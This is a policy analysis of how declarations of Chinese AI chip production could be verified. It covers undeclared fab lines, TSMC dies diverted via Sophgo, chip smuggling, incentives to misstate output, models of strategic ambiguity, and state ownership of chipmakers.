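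Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that SiEn, Pensun and Huawei's fab in Dongguan had sold stockpiled American equipment, some of it never used, to SMIC's most advanced Shanghai fab. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says the parties negotiated the sale in the last quarter of 2024 and completed it in the first quarter of 2025. SiEn and Pensun had told American suppliers that they would use the tools only for chips less advanced than 14 nanometres, and had denied any link with Huawei.

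If this account is right, anyone watching the SiEn and Pensun sites would have seen fabs with few customers while capacity grew at SMIC. Inspectors would therefore have to track individual machines as well as buildings, and a declaration would need to list major tools by serial number and report every move.

Even the number of sites is uncertain. CSIS mentions one Huawei fab in Dongguan, and Nikkei Asia names Dongguan Guangmao, which may be the same site. Guangmao started in late 2023, and Nikkei reported on it about two years later.

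Hua Hong's Fab 8a is a clearer example of a fab missing from a public list, the one on the company's own website. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered American suppliers to stop certain shipments to it. According to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, sources believed the fab was still under construction. If so, the US government knew of the site before it could have made any chips.

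### Advanced lines in older fabs

The same letters covered Hua Hong's Fab 6 in Shanghai, which Hua Hong's contract-chipmaking business, Huali, openly lists as a plant for 22- and 28-nanometre chips. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters story from March, reported that Huali had been developing a 7-nanometre process there since 2025. Huali planned capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The Chinese chip designer Biren was already using the line to prototype a design.

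Reuters reported the project, citing four people with knowledge of it, between about three and fifteen months after the research began and before mass production. A teardown would have had to wait for a product. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional panel, noted in 2026 that Fab 6 was still not on the Entity List. It warned that a fab like this may already have all its tools by the time governments agree that it is advanced.

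Sometimes an older fab and an advanced one are neighbours. Patel and colleagues report that an automated overhead track carries wafers between two SMIC fabs, so that they work as one plant. One was on the Entity List, while the other could import many tools for older processes. When this account appeared in October 2024, SMIC had been making 7-nanometre-class chips for more than three years, but Patel and colleagues do not say how old the track is.

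The claim about the bridge comes from SemiAnalysis, not from a published US finding. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it listed SMIC's Shanghai research subsidiary that December because the company had acquired or tried to acquire American tools that might support advanced production at listed firms. The bureau did not mention a bridge. Covington notes that the accompanying rule gave exporters a new warning sign about fabs that are supposedly not advanced. A production declaration should treat connected buildings as one plant and count the wafers that pass between them.

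Process names are a poor guide to what a line makes. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT renamed a memory process from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19 under a new method of calculating the relevant dimension, which took the unchanged process outside US controls. In December 2024 the United States replaced the test based on that dimension with two measurements for DRAM. A chip now counts as advanced if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. A laboratory can check both on a sample, so a declaration could use similar definitions instead of companies' process names.

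### Missing output from a declared line

No Chinese fab is publicly known to have hidden output from a line it had reported, since no fab has had to report a line's output. But a dispute about SMIC's yield shows how much output could go undeclared. In February 2025 the Financial Times put the yield of SMIC's AI chips at roughly 40 per cent. CSIS's industry sources insisted it was 20 per cent, or about 16 fully working Ascend 910B dies from the 80 on each wafer.

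CSIS suggests that the higher figure may include dies that work with reduced performance, so both figures could be correct. If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for these dies, the counts under the two definitions would differ by 320,000 dies a month, enough for 160,000 two-die chips before packaging losses. SMIC also makes phone chips on those lines, so the real difference would be smaller. Inspectors could resolve the discrepancy by checking the test results for each die and retesting the rejects, but outsiders have only conflicting accounts from anonymous sources.

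### TSMC dies bought through Sophgo

Huawei also obtained dies from a plant outside China. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC made nearly three million of them for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own product and diverted them to Huawei. Officials told CSIS the number was more than two million.

SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers this way. At an illustrative price of $10,000 a wafer, that would buy 50,000 wafers, or about 4 million candidate dies of the 910B's size. Two million good dies would mean a yield of 50 per cent, and three million a yield of 75 per cent. CSIS cites a defect-free yield of about 41.5 per cent for Nvidia's larger dies on the same generation of TSMC process in 2020. Two million good dies is therefore easy to reconcile with the assumed price, but three million would require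 a better yield, cheaper wafers or some partly working dies.

If TSMC started production in 2023, the teardown that exposed the arrangement came 10 to 22 months later. A few days after the teardown, Patel and colleagues put the volume at "thousands" of wafers and called it relatively low. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis had raised its estimate to more than 2.9 million dies. Three million dies would require at least 37,500 wafers, even if every die worked.

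A declaration limited to chips made in China could be complete without including any of these dies. Taiwan's authorities could declare the right number of dies but name the wrong customer. The dies would belong in China's stock figures, so inspectors would have to compare the Chinese and Taiwanese records and ask Sophgo where its chips were. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security set out extra customer checks for contract chipmakers and packaging firms to carry out. The House committee still considers the exceptions for smaller chips a serious weakness.

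### Stocks

Stored parts are harder to find than production because storing them takes almost no power, few staff and no regular deliveries. Three million 910B dies on uncut wafers would weigh less than five tonnes without their boxes, and one storeroom could hold them.

The best evidence about imported parts is in the records of the foreign companies that sold them. If inspectors know how many dies TSMC delivered and how many Huawei has used, they can calculate how many should be in stock, in scrap or with another owner. The same calculation applies to the HBM that Huawei bought before the US controls of December 2024. CSIS reports that news of the planned controls had leaked four months earlier, which gave Huawei ample time to buy.

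Chinese-made stock from before an agreement is harder to check, because the fabs that made it may hold the only records. If a state later declared more finished chips than its declared dies could supply, inspectors would know that some stock was missing from the first declaration. But they would find no discrepancy in the accounts if the state hid the finished chips too.

### A hidden line of 5,000 wafers a month

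A state with an undeclared line that starts 5,000 wafers a month could supply logic for 1.5 million chips the size of the Ascend 950 each year, at the earlier estimate of 25 two-die chips per wafer. That equals Epoch AI's estimate of all Ascend production in 2026. If 80 per cent survived packaging, the state would have 1.2 million accelerators, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents.

This result depends heavily on die size and yield. For the 910C's larger dies, CSIS's source implies only eight chips per wafer. The same line would then supply logic for 480,000 chips a year, of which 360,000 would survive packaging at the 75 per cent rate CSIS reports.

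The table uses the 950's smaller dies. Its electricity and staff figures are rough assumptions, based on about 1,500 kilowatt-hours per wafer and the usual size of a fab's workforce.

| What the line needs | Amount | Would it show? |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, at four stacks per chip | 500,000 stacks a month | Very likely, if inspectors count at the memory plants |
| Ordinary DRAM instead, as in the 950PR | 12,000 wafers a month | Probably not, at 3 to 4 per cent of CXMT's capacity |
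| Silicon interposers for the HBM version | 4,200 wafers a month | Likely, if inspectors cover the packaging plants |
| Lithography | Three or four scanners in constant use | Only if someone tracks each machine |
| Electricity | About 10 megawatts | Not on its own |
| Staff | Several hundred people | Possibly, through leaks |
| Blank wafers | 5,000 a month | Probably not, at about 1 per cent of SMIC's capacity |

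High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be the best clue to the hidden line. Even at the rate forecast for the end of 2026, CXMT would make only about 530,000 working stacks a month. The hidden line would need almost all of them, leaving hardly any for declared chips. A state that wanted the extra chips would therefore also need hidden HBM production or a large stock of HBM.

A hidden line making only the 950PR would avoid this limit, because that version probably uses ordinary memory. The state could also store the dies until HBM became available, in which case neither memory nor packaging would reveal the line at first.

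Packaging would be the next place to look. If each interposer wafer holds 30 packages, the HBM version would need about a quarter of the 16,000 wafers a month that SJ Semiconductor planned for one project. That much work would be hard to hide from resident inspectors at a declared plant.

The machines would be difficult to trace through sales records alone. According to CSIS's sources, in December 2024 SMIC had enough scanners for 85,000 wafers a month across its two main advanced fabs, but lacked American etching, deposition and inspection tools. Three or four more scanners would be hard to notice among that many. The House committee cites a Financial Times report that Chinese fabs were improving older ASML scanners with second-hand parts and outside engineers, so capacity can grow without buying more scanners.

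Tool purchases have nevertheless exposed some supply routes. The Express Tribune reports that the US government listed two Chinese firms, GMC Semiconductor and Jicun, for acquiring equipment for SMIC's Beijing plants. Purchases of gases, filters and spare parts can also help reveal undeclared production lines, because a working fab needs these supplies continually.

Power use would narrow the search for an undeclared line but would not identify it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a utility can see a steady 10-megawatt load, but that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and ordinary fabs have similar loads. If the line were inside a declared fab, its electricity use would be a small part of the fab's total.

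Staff may be the most useful source of clues that doesn't depend on inspections, since Huali's line became known through people. But leaks are unpredictable, and Chinese secrecy law could make them rarer, as a later section explains.

### Could China build a covert fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue in their 2026 study that covert fabs cannot now produce frontier AI chips because a fab for such chips is too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to remain true for the next few years. Their argument rests partly on the narrow supply chain for frontier chips.

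They accept that covert fabs will become feasible if an agreement has to cover smaller amounts of computing. They argue that even then, a fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centres inspectors would already be looking for, so hidden data centres would become a serious problem before hidden fabs did. They also recommend tracking chipmaking equipment to strengthen controls on fabs.

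The Huawei-linked network supports their argument as it applies to buildings. In 2024 Patel and colleagues published satellite pictures of several sites. One showed Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted company, building a clean room across the street from PengXinWei. Another showed a new Pensun fab beside SMIC. A foreign company could find these buildings with commercial images, so a government could too.

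The images could not show who would control the tools, what process each line would run or who would buy the chips. Patel and colleagues inferred the risk largely from location and ownership, but two fabs on the same street may share nothing. CSIS's account of the later transfer from Pensun to SMIC makes the suspicion more credible, though it relies on unnamed sources. Huali's project needed no new building because the company developed the process in an already known fab.

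The argument against covert fabs is therefore convincing about hidden buildings, but it does not address visible buildings whose purpose is hidden. It also concerns only frontier chips, whereas an agreement that counts computing capacity would include SMIC's 7-nanometre-class chips.

At the assumed power use, the 5,000-wafer line would draw about as much electricity as one data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the smallest that Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find reliably. A fab would probably be easier to recognise than a data centre because of its clean room, gas supply and water treatment. But missing the line would matter far more than missing one such data centre, because each year it could supply enough chips for 60 of them.

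Monitoring every plant that could make AI chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, would solve much of the problem of hidden purposes, because inspectors would visit Fab 6 however Huali described it. Present arrangements fall far short of this. According to a congressional letter quoted by the House committee, American checks on exported tools need advance permission from Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange, and happen under security escort.

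### Smuggled finished chips

Inspectors could find every fab, production line and store of parts in China and still underestimate its computing capacity, because smugglers also bring in chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. The median estimate equals three quarters of the computing capacity Epoch AI expects from all the Ascend chips made in 2026.

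Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. For chips leaving legal supply chains, it added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated claims and for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For chips on sale inside China, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales per seller and allowed for buyers who used no middleman, which gave about 700,000.

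The two estimates agree fairly well, but both involve a lot of guesswork. In the first, Epoch AI assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that outsiders have detected about a quarter of the smuggled chips. The true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. Courts have not yet ruled on many of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

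A Chinese production declaration would not cover these chips because China did not make them. Most are Nvidia processors with logic from TSMC. Even if Taiwan accurately declared their production and China accurately declared all its own output, neither declaration would show that the chips had moved to China.

Finding undeclared chips requires a register of chips in use, checked against sales and import records. Bloomberg's investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how such a check might work. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia counted the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so went to China, but an inspector would know from the difference how many chips to ask about.

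## Why a sanctioned producer might overstate or understate its output

A state may hide a production line to make its output look small, but it can also gain by declaring chips it never made. Which lie is more tempting depends on what other governments will do with the figure.

### Reasons to declare too little

The argument for understating has four premises:

1. Foreign governments choose targets for sanctions partly by finding out who makes advanced chips.
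2. A plant that declares little advanced output looks less important, and so do the companies that sell it tools and spare parts.
3. Other governments cannot quickly disprove a low figure.
4. If an agreement caps output, the state can exceed the cap by one chip for every chip it leaves out.

The third premise is strong, because public data would not expose a declaration that left out half of SMIC's advanced wafers. The second is weaker than it looks. Washington stopped some shipments to Hua Hong's Fab 6 in April 2026, while the plant was still developing its 7-nanometre process, so having almost no advanced output did not protect it. US officials apparently reacted to what the plant was preparing to make. A sanctioned state would therefore gain more by omitting a plant, or by describing it as a 28-nanometre fab, than by understating a known plant's output by ten per cent.

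### Reasons to declare too much

The argument for overstating also has four premises:

1. American controls on chip sales to China rest partly on the belief that China cannot make enough chips of its own.
2. If Chinese output looks high, those controls seem to cost American companies sales without depriving China of much.
3. Customers, investors and local officials prefer to back a producer that looks successful.
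4. If an agreement sets each state's limit from its past output, a higher past figure brings a higher limit.

One American decision supports the first two premises. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reports that President Trump let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in December 2025 after concluding that Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. In a letter protesting the decision, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2025), quoted a report that it also took into account estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI has since put that year's 910C production at about 430,000. An estimate that now looks several times too high therefore helped loosen an export control, although there is no public sign that the estimate came from China.

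A high figure would have the opposite effect on controls on chipmaking tools, because it would suggest that China was using its existing machines well and should not get more. *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025), an annotated translation, similarly argues in its commentary that Beijing and Huawei have every reason to play down their capacity, so that Washington will think it gives little away by easing controls on the inputs to chipmaking. A state that wanted both finished chips and tools would have reasons both to overstate and to understate its output.

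### How the rule changes the direction

| Rule | Lie that pays | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on annual output | Too low | Omitted chips do not count against the cap |
| Cut from a baseline year | Too high for the baseline year, too low afterwards | The limit is a share of the declared baseline |
| Duty to report, without limits | Neither, by itself | Any gain comes from how other states react |
| Sanctions tied to capability | Too low to avoid tool controls, too high to weaken chip controls | Each control responds differently to a high figure |

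Suppose a state made 1 million accelerators in the baseline year and has to cut its output by 20 per cent. Its limit should be 800,000. If it falsely declares 1.2 million for the baseline year, its limit becomes 960,000, and it has to cut only 40,000 accelerators instead of 200,000.

The oil exporters in OPEC+ are in a dispute of this kind. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) reported that in November 2025 their ministers agreed to use each member's assessed production capacity as the baseline for its output targets from 2027. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC+ holds October production targets steady as focus shifts to 2027 quotas* points out that countries with new capacity have an incentive to seek higher baselines, and that an increase for one can affect the share left for others. The American consulting firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton made the assessments.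 Iraq reportedly rejected its own as too low (Hürriyet Daily News, *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*), then held up the whole assessment at the 29 November meeting (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*). Iraq may be right about its capacity, but a country that merely wanted a larger quota would raise the same objection.

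An outside auditor also has to be acceptable to the states it audits. Russia, Iran and Venezuela, all under US sanctions, objected to an American firm auditing their oil capacity, and the firm would not assess them, according to Business Recorder's *OPEC+ members to undergo annual oil capacity audit under new plan*. China would probably also object to an American auditor for its fabs.

A baseline rule can also encourage producers to raise their actual output. The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 agreement to phase down a group of refrigerants, used 2020 to 2022 as China's baseline period. Some Chinese producers built plants faster to have them ready before the period began and compete for larger quotas, according to China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020). Annual capacity for one refrigerant, R32, grew by 80,000 tonnes in 2019. The Environmental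 Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says the cap left China room to increase its emissions.

If an AI agreement announced a future baseline year, fabs could respond by making as many chips as possible and declaring them truthfully. Negotiators could avoid this by choosing a year that had already ended. Inspectors would then have to rely on old digital records, which are hard to authenticate.

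### When a lie pays

A state gains from a false declaration if:

G > p × L

A state gains by understating its output if the extra production is worth more to it than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose an agreement caps output at 1 million accelerators, and a state makes 1.2 million but declares 1 million. It gains 200,000 accelerators, but if inspectors catch it, it loses 500,000 from its future allowance. At a 30 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is 150,000, so the state still gains by lying. At 40 per cent, the expected loss equals the gain, and above that the state does better to declare honestly. If it also had to give up the hidden chips when caught, a chance of about 29 per cent would be enough to deter it.

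How the penalty is set affects which lies remain attractive. A fixed penalty equivalent to 500,000 chips would deter a state from hiding 20,000 even if the chance of detection were just over 4 per cent. If the penalty were two and a half times the hidden amount, the chance of detection would have to exceed 40 per cent to deter a lie of any size. Small omissions are harder to find, so a proportional penalty would make them the safest way to cheat.

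Inspectors should also find it easier to expose overstated current output than understated output. They can ask to see the declared chips and check whether the declared memory supply was large enough to build them. To expose an understatement, they have to find something the state has not declared. Overstatement is harder to expose for a past baseline year, because the plant may since have sold the chips and thrown away the scrap.

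### What Chinese producers say in public

Inspectors do not check interviews or product roadmaps, and no treaty penalizes exaggeration in them. Huawei is also unlisted, so it does not have a listed company's duty to disclose information to investors. The main risk of a false boast is lost credibility. Public statements can therefore show what a company wants people to believe, but they are a poor guide to what a state would formally declare.

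A June 2025 interview with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, can apparently be read as evidence of a motive either to understate or to overstate. Ren told the *People's Daily* that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company's individual chips were still a generation behind. He also said that by stacking and clustering chips, Huawei could get computing results that "match the state of the art". Moolenaar's letter cites a Reuters report of the interview as evidence that Huawei promotes the 910C as a genuine rival to Nvidia's chips, even though the report's headline was about American exaggeration.

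Four months before the interview, Ren had sounded more confident. According to CSIS, he told Xi Jinping that earlier worries about the lack of domestic advanced chips had eased, and that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working towards over 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2028. The audience may explain the change of tone, since Xi can direct money and factory capacity to Huawei, and Washington can restrict its supplies. Neither statement included an output figure that anyone could check, and the two do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can be behind and still be improving.

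Huawei's roadmaps are more specific. They give performance figures and launch dates that outsiders can test when the chips appear. They do not always make Huawei look strong. Carnegie Endowment (2025) used Huawei's own forecast that it would not match the H200 until late 2027 as evidence of how far behind China was. The roadmaps are probably meant mainly for customers, who need to plan their purchases.

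*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its 960DT chip forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. An early launch would not show that Chinese fabs were making more, because Huawei has reportedly told some buyers that the chip will mostly contain Korean memory.

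SMIC has disclosed less about its manufacturing processes since the United States sanctioned it in December 2020. It had announced N+1 earlier that year, but outsiders had to discover N+2 and N+3 for themselves. It later stopped reporting revenue by process too. The timing suggests that SMIC wants to avoid further sanctions and protect its suppliers, though it may also be hiding its methods from competitors. Either way, SMIC has withheld figures, which is less risky than publishing false ones.

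The difference between the companies makes commercial sense. Huawei has to persuade customers to buy its chips, while SMIC has to keep getting foreign tools and parts. If declarations follow the same pattern, inspectors should be more suspicious of low figures from fabs and high figures from designers.

The reported national targets for advanced wafers are weaker evidence. Nikkei Asia learned of them from unnamed sources, not from a government announcement, so they do not show that Beijing wanted to impress anyone abroad. An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC also doubted that Chinese fabs could expand so quickly. Official targets can still pressure local governments and companies to report progress.

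### Overstatement for subsidy: Wuhan Hongxin

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) shows how much a Chinese chip project could gain by exaggerating. A private company and a district government in Wuhan founded it in November 2017. *Out of bargaining chips*, Gan's account of an investigation by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reports that the private founder used a false name and falsely claimed to be a vice-president of TSMC. The founder promised 1.8 billion yuan for a 90 per cent stake but never paid it. HSMC nevertheless announced plans for processes as advanced as 7 nanometres and said it would be second only to TSMC and Samsung.

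The district government put 200 million yuan into HSMC at the start and another 8 billion in 2019. HSMC hired a respected former TSMC executive, Chiang Shang-Yi, and bought an ASML lithography machine, which made the project look real. By the end of 2019 it had received a total of 15.3 billion yuan. In January 2020 it mortgaged the machine for 580 million yuan. When local officials admitted in July 2020 that the project could not continue, HSMC had little more than 10 million yuan left. It closed in June 2021 without commercially producing any chips, according to Fortune (2024).

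Even accounts of HSMC's failure repeated the inflated numbers. Peng writes in *Have HSMC’s hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?* that 128 billion yuan had vanished, which is more than eight times what HSMC received and close to the $20 billion it had advertised as the project's size.

The gain from lying was billions of yuan and the expected loss was apparently small, which helps explain the HSMC case. An investor told 36Kr that when local governments discover fraud, they absorb the losses and stop talking about it. HSMC's founder was said to be running a dozen other chip projects afterwards. Other firms also made bold claims. In South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*, a former technology chief of Huawei's cloud business said many design firms claimed breakthrough products within 12 to 18 months, even though a new chip takes at least six years.

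HSMC exaggerated its abilities and plans to Chinese officials, rather than its past output to foreign inspectors. An inspector who asked to see finished wafers would have exposed it immediately. A working fab that overstated its output by 20 per cent to keep a subsidy would be much harder to catch, and the state might unknowingly pass on the false figure.

### Motives of people who estimate Chinese output

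American officials, exporters and campaigners also have reasons to prefer high or low figures. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave Congress the low estimate of 200,000 Ascend chips in June 2025, when lawmakers were worried about Chinese gains. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked. But he also warned against a "false sense of security" and said China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

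In an interview published two days before Kessler gave his figure, Ren also said Huawei was weaker than many people thought. Each man had his own reason to say so, and later outside estimates were about four times Kessler's figure. If a Chinese declaration matches an American estimate, inspectors should check whether both sides benefit from the same number before treating the match as confirmation.

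Nvidia benefits from high estimates, because strong Chinese competition makes the restrictions on its own sales look pointless. Schneider notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described Huawei as a powerful rival that had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 per cent. The Information found little data to support that claim. Bernstein Research, cited by Nikkei Asia, put Nvidia's share at 66 per cent in 2024. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems at scale was "a fact".

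Supporters of controls tend to cite low figures. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, estimated that Huawei would produce 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. On these figures, selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) used an estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of American output in 2026 as evidence that controls were working. Feith also called for action against dozens of fabs reportedly making restricted chips for Huawei. Both claims could be true, since many of the fabs may be small or new.

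An estimate can be right even if its source has a motive to skew it. McGuire's argument is more convincing because McGuire assumes 800,000 Ascends in 2025, near the top of the published range, which makes Huawei look stronger than a lower figure would. The officials who considered "a few million" 910Cs relied on a number that favoured the decision they made, so that number needed more checking.

### Would China gain from keeping others uncertain?

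A state can also refuse to declare anything. Saddam Hussein did not want to remove all doubt about whether Iraq had weapons, even when it had none, because he feared that doing so would invite an attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models this "deterrence by doubt" as a game between a big power and a small one.

The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors. The big power, which may be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist, decides whether to attack. Doves never attack, and hawks attack even an armed opponent. Opportunists attack if they learn that the small power is unarmed, but normally leave an armed one alone. There is also a small chance that the small power is "crazy" and would share its weapons with terrorists, so revealing weapons meant as a deterrent could provoke an attack.

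If inspections reveal everything, an unarmed state has no protection from opportunists, so it always tries to arm. If nobody inspects, doubt gives it some protection and it has less need of weapons. For an ordinary small power, arming then pays only if:

chance of attack > k ÷ (σ × γ)

k is the cost of the programme, σ is its chance of success, and γ is how much the weapons would help in an attack. When the right-hand side is large enough, the small power often chooses not to arm, and even the big power can be better off not inspecting. When that side is small, the small power will probably arm anyway, and opportunists prefer inspections. If the programme is so expensive that the small power would not arm even under full inspection, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity.

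When the model is applied to chips, advanced fabs take the place of weapons, and tighter export controls take the place of an attack. In the model, the big power cannot promise to ignore what inspectors find. This part of the model fits chips well, because Washington would have trouble promising not to use a list of fabs to choose sanctions targets. A later section covers this problem.

Other assumptions in Baliga and Sjöström's model fit chipmaking badly. Its inspectors never make mistakes, while inspectors at a fab could miss good dies recorded as scrap. The model also leaves out prestige, and Baliga and Sjöström accept that ambiguity would break down if prestige mattered too much. Chinese state media celebrate advances in chips, and one industry expert in Ma's article calls their momentum "unstoppable". Strength also does not reliably deter controls. It helped to loosen them for the H200,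 but signs of advanced production at SMIC and Hua Hong led Washington to restrict their suppliers.

China also seems likely to build fabs whether or not it discloses them. Feith argues that China's drive for self-reliance long predates the recent controls. If so, China is closer to the model's case of a small power that arms anyway, and tolerating secrecy would do little to slow it. Under the model, other governments then have little reason to accept ambiguity, even if China prefers it.

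*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, a paper in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, models a situation closer to China's. A nation faces one adversary that would attack if the nation looked weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. For China, the American government can act as both, keeping chip controls because China looks weak and tightening tool controls because it looks strong. In the model, whether ambiguity is worthwhile depends partly on how accurate the adversaries' intelligence is. As teardowns and outside estimates improve, China would have less to gain by refusing to declare its output.

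## Whether declarations are credible when the state owns the chipmakers

A Chinese production declaration would come from a government that owns large parts of the industry it describes. Whether this makes the figures less credible depends on what the government can make each firm do. It can influence a firm by owning shares in it, funding it or giving it orders, and it can do any one of these without the others.

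### Who owns the firms

SMIC has no majority shareholder. At the end of June 2026, China Information and Communication Technology Group, a central state-owned company, held 13.50 per cent, and the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the national chip fund, held 6.80 per cent. Three smaller state holders bring the state's total to about 23 per cent. The true share may be higher, because a Hong Kong clearing company holds another 55 per cent for investors whom SMIC's filing does not name.

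The national chip fund also invests in Hua Hong, which the Shanghai city government controls through a parent group. Hua Hong Semiconductor's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the Ministry of Finance among the fund's shareholders. State control is clearest at the packaging firm JCET. According to IC Online's *China Resources Successfully Takes Control of JCET Group*, a subsidiary of the state conglomerate China Resources acquired 22.53 per cent of JCET in 2024, buying part of the stake from the chip fund, and took a majority of the board seats.

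CXMT says nobody controls it. Its largest shareholder, a partnership called Qinghui Jidian, held 21.67 per cent before CXMT's listing in July 2026 and 19.50 per cent afterwards. CXMT explained the partnership's rules to the Shanghai stock exchange in December 2025. CXMT's founder, Zhu Yiming, manages the partnership through a firm that owns 0.01 per cent of it. Hefei's economic development zone owns 51.09 per cent and the city of Hefei owns 48.90 per cent. Zhu's firm decides how the partnership votes on ordinary matters. Major decisions, such as a merger or a change to CXMT's charter, need the agreement of all three partners, but if they disagree, the development zone prevails because it has the largest share.

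The city, Anhui province and the second national chip fund also own CXMT shares directly. With the partnership's stake, their holdings come to about 45 per cent after the listing. But according to CXMT, the three nominated only four of its 11 directors. The city and the development zone have also promised not to seek control. The city does not always agree with management. In May 2023 its nominee voted against extra borrowing by a CXMT subsidiary, while Zhu's nominee voted for it.

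These facts support CXMT's claim by the standard of a stock exchange, which needs to know whether one shareholder can outvote the others. Foreign governments would need to know whether Beijing could get the city, the province and the fund to support the same false figure, and a boardroom dispute about debt is weak evidence that it could not.

Huawei is formally private. Its *Corporate Fact Sheet* states that 169,054 current and retired employees own the whole company, and that its founder, Ren Zhengfei, had about 0.59 per cent at the end of 2025. However, *Who Owns Huawei?* (Balding and Clarke, 2019) found that a "trade union committee" held about 99 per cent of the parent company, and that employees had at most a contractual right to share in profits. The paper argued that if the committee worked like other Chinese trade unions, which are public bodies, Huawei might be "effectively state-owned".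 Huawei held a press conference to rebut the paper (Li, *South China Morning Post*). Clarke later said that the state-ownership claim was hypothetical and depended on the union exercising control. No public evidence shows that the union does so.

### Money and orders

The state has gained less formal control from its funding than the amounts might suggest. Hefei's investment companies paid 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase of CXMT's project, according to Wang and colleagues, and kept their stakes through years of losses. Silicon UK's *China’s SMIC, Huawei Amongst Top Gov’t Funding Recipients* listed Huawei, in which the state has no declared shares, among the largest recipients of government funding in 2024.

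Government orders matter more for a declaration's credibility than ownership, and the government apparently gives orders to firms it does not own. CSIS describes reports that Beijing put Huawei, SMIC and two toolmakers at the centre of a national chip programme in March 2023. Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025) reported in the newspaper Mint that officials had begun intervening in how SMIC distributes its output to give Huawei priority. Nikkei Asia similarly describes officials dividing capacity among chip designers, with Huawei getting the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit and others.

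Both accounts rely on unnamed sources but agree on the main point. If they are right, Huawei's private ownership would not make its delivery records an independent check on SMIC's figures, because the two companies could receive the same instruction.

### Why agreement might prove nothing

Suppose SMIC reports 20,000 advanced wafers a month, its auditor approves the accounts and a ministry confirms the number. A sceptic could argue as follows:

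1. The Chinese government can reward or punish the company, the auditor and the ministry.
2. If it wanted a false figure, all three would confirm it.
3. They would also confirm a true figure.
4. Their agreement is therefore equally likely in both cases, and adds no evidence.

How much three confirmations should raise confidence in a declaration depends on whether the checkers are independent of each other and of Beijing. Suppose an independent checker would confirm a true declaration 90 per cent of the time and a false one 30 per cent of the time. Someone who starts at even odds should be 96 per cent confident after three independent confirmations. If the second and third checkers only repeat the first, confidence should be 75 per cent. If all three would confirm anything Beijing declared, confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

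The strongest argument against scepticism is that the state doesn't own the companies' auditors, but the auditors' foreign names offer less reassurance than they seem to. Deloitte's Chinese firm audits CXMT, and KPMG has audited Huawei since 2000. Deloitte China (2026) says that its partners in China own it and that each firm in the global network is liable only for its own acts. The Ministry of Finance, which invests in the national chip fund, also regulates China's accounting firms. An auditor could still expose a manager who invented sales to deceive shareholders, but it would be much less likely to expose a false figure that the government had ordered. A financial audit also does not normally involve counting good dies.

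The second premise is plausible for a lie that Beijing directs, but not for every wrong figure. If SMIC were deceiving the ministry, the ministry would have a reason to find out. Agreement between their figures would then be real evidence that the figures were accurate, but foreign governments could not easily tell whether Beijing was directing a lie.

### Replies to the sceptic

Arms control does not depend on trusting the state that makes a declaration. Under the nuclear agreements that Baker reviews, states declare their material or weapons, and inspectors or the other side then check those declarations. The American-Soviet missile treaties are a particularly close comparison because the Soviet state owned the factories as well as the missiles. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which detected the few known attempts at serious violations.

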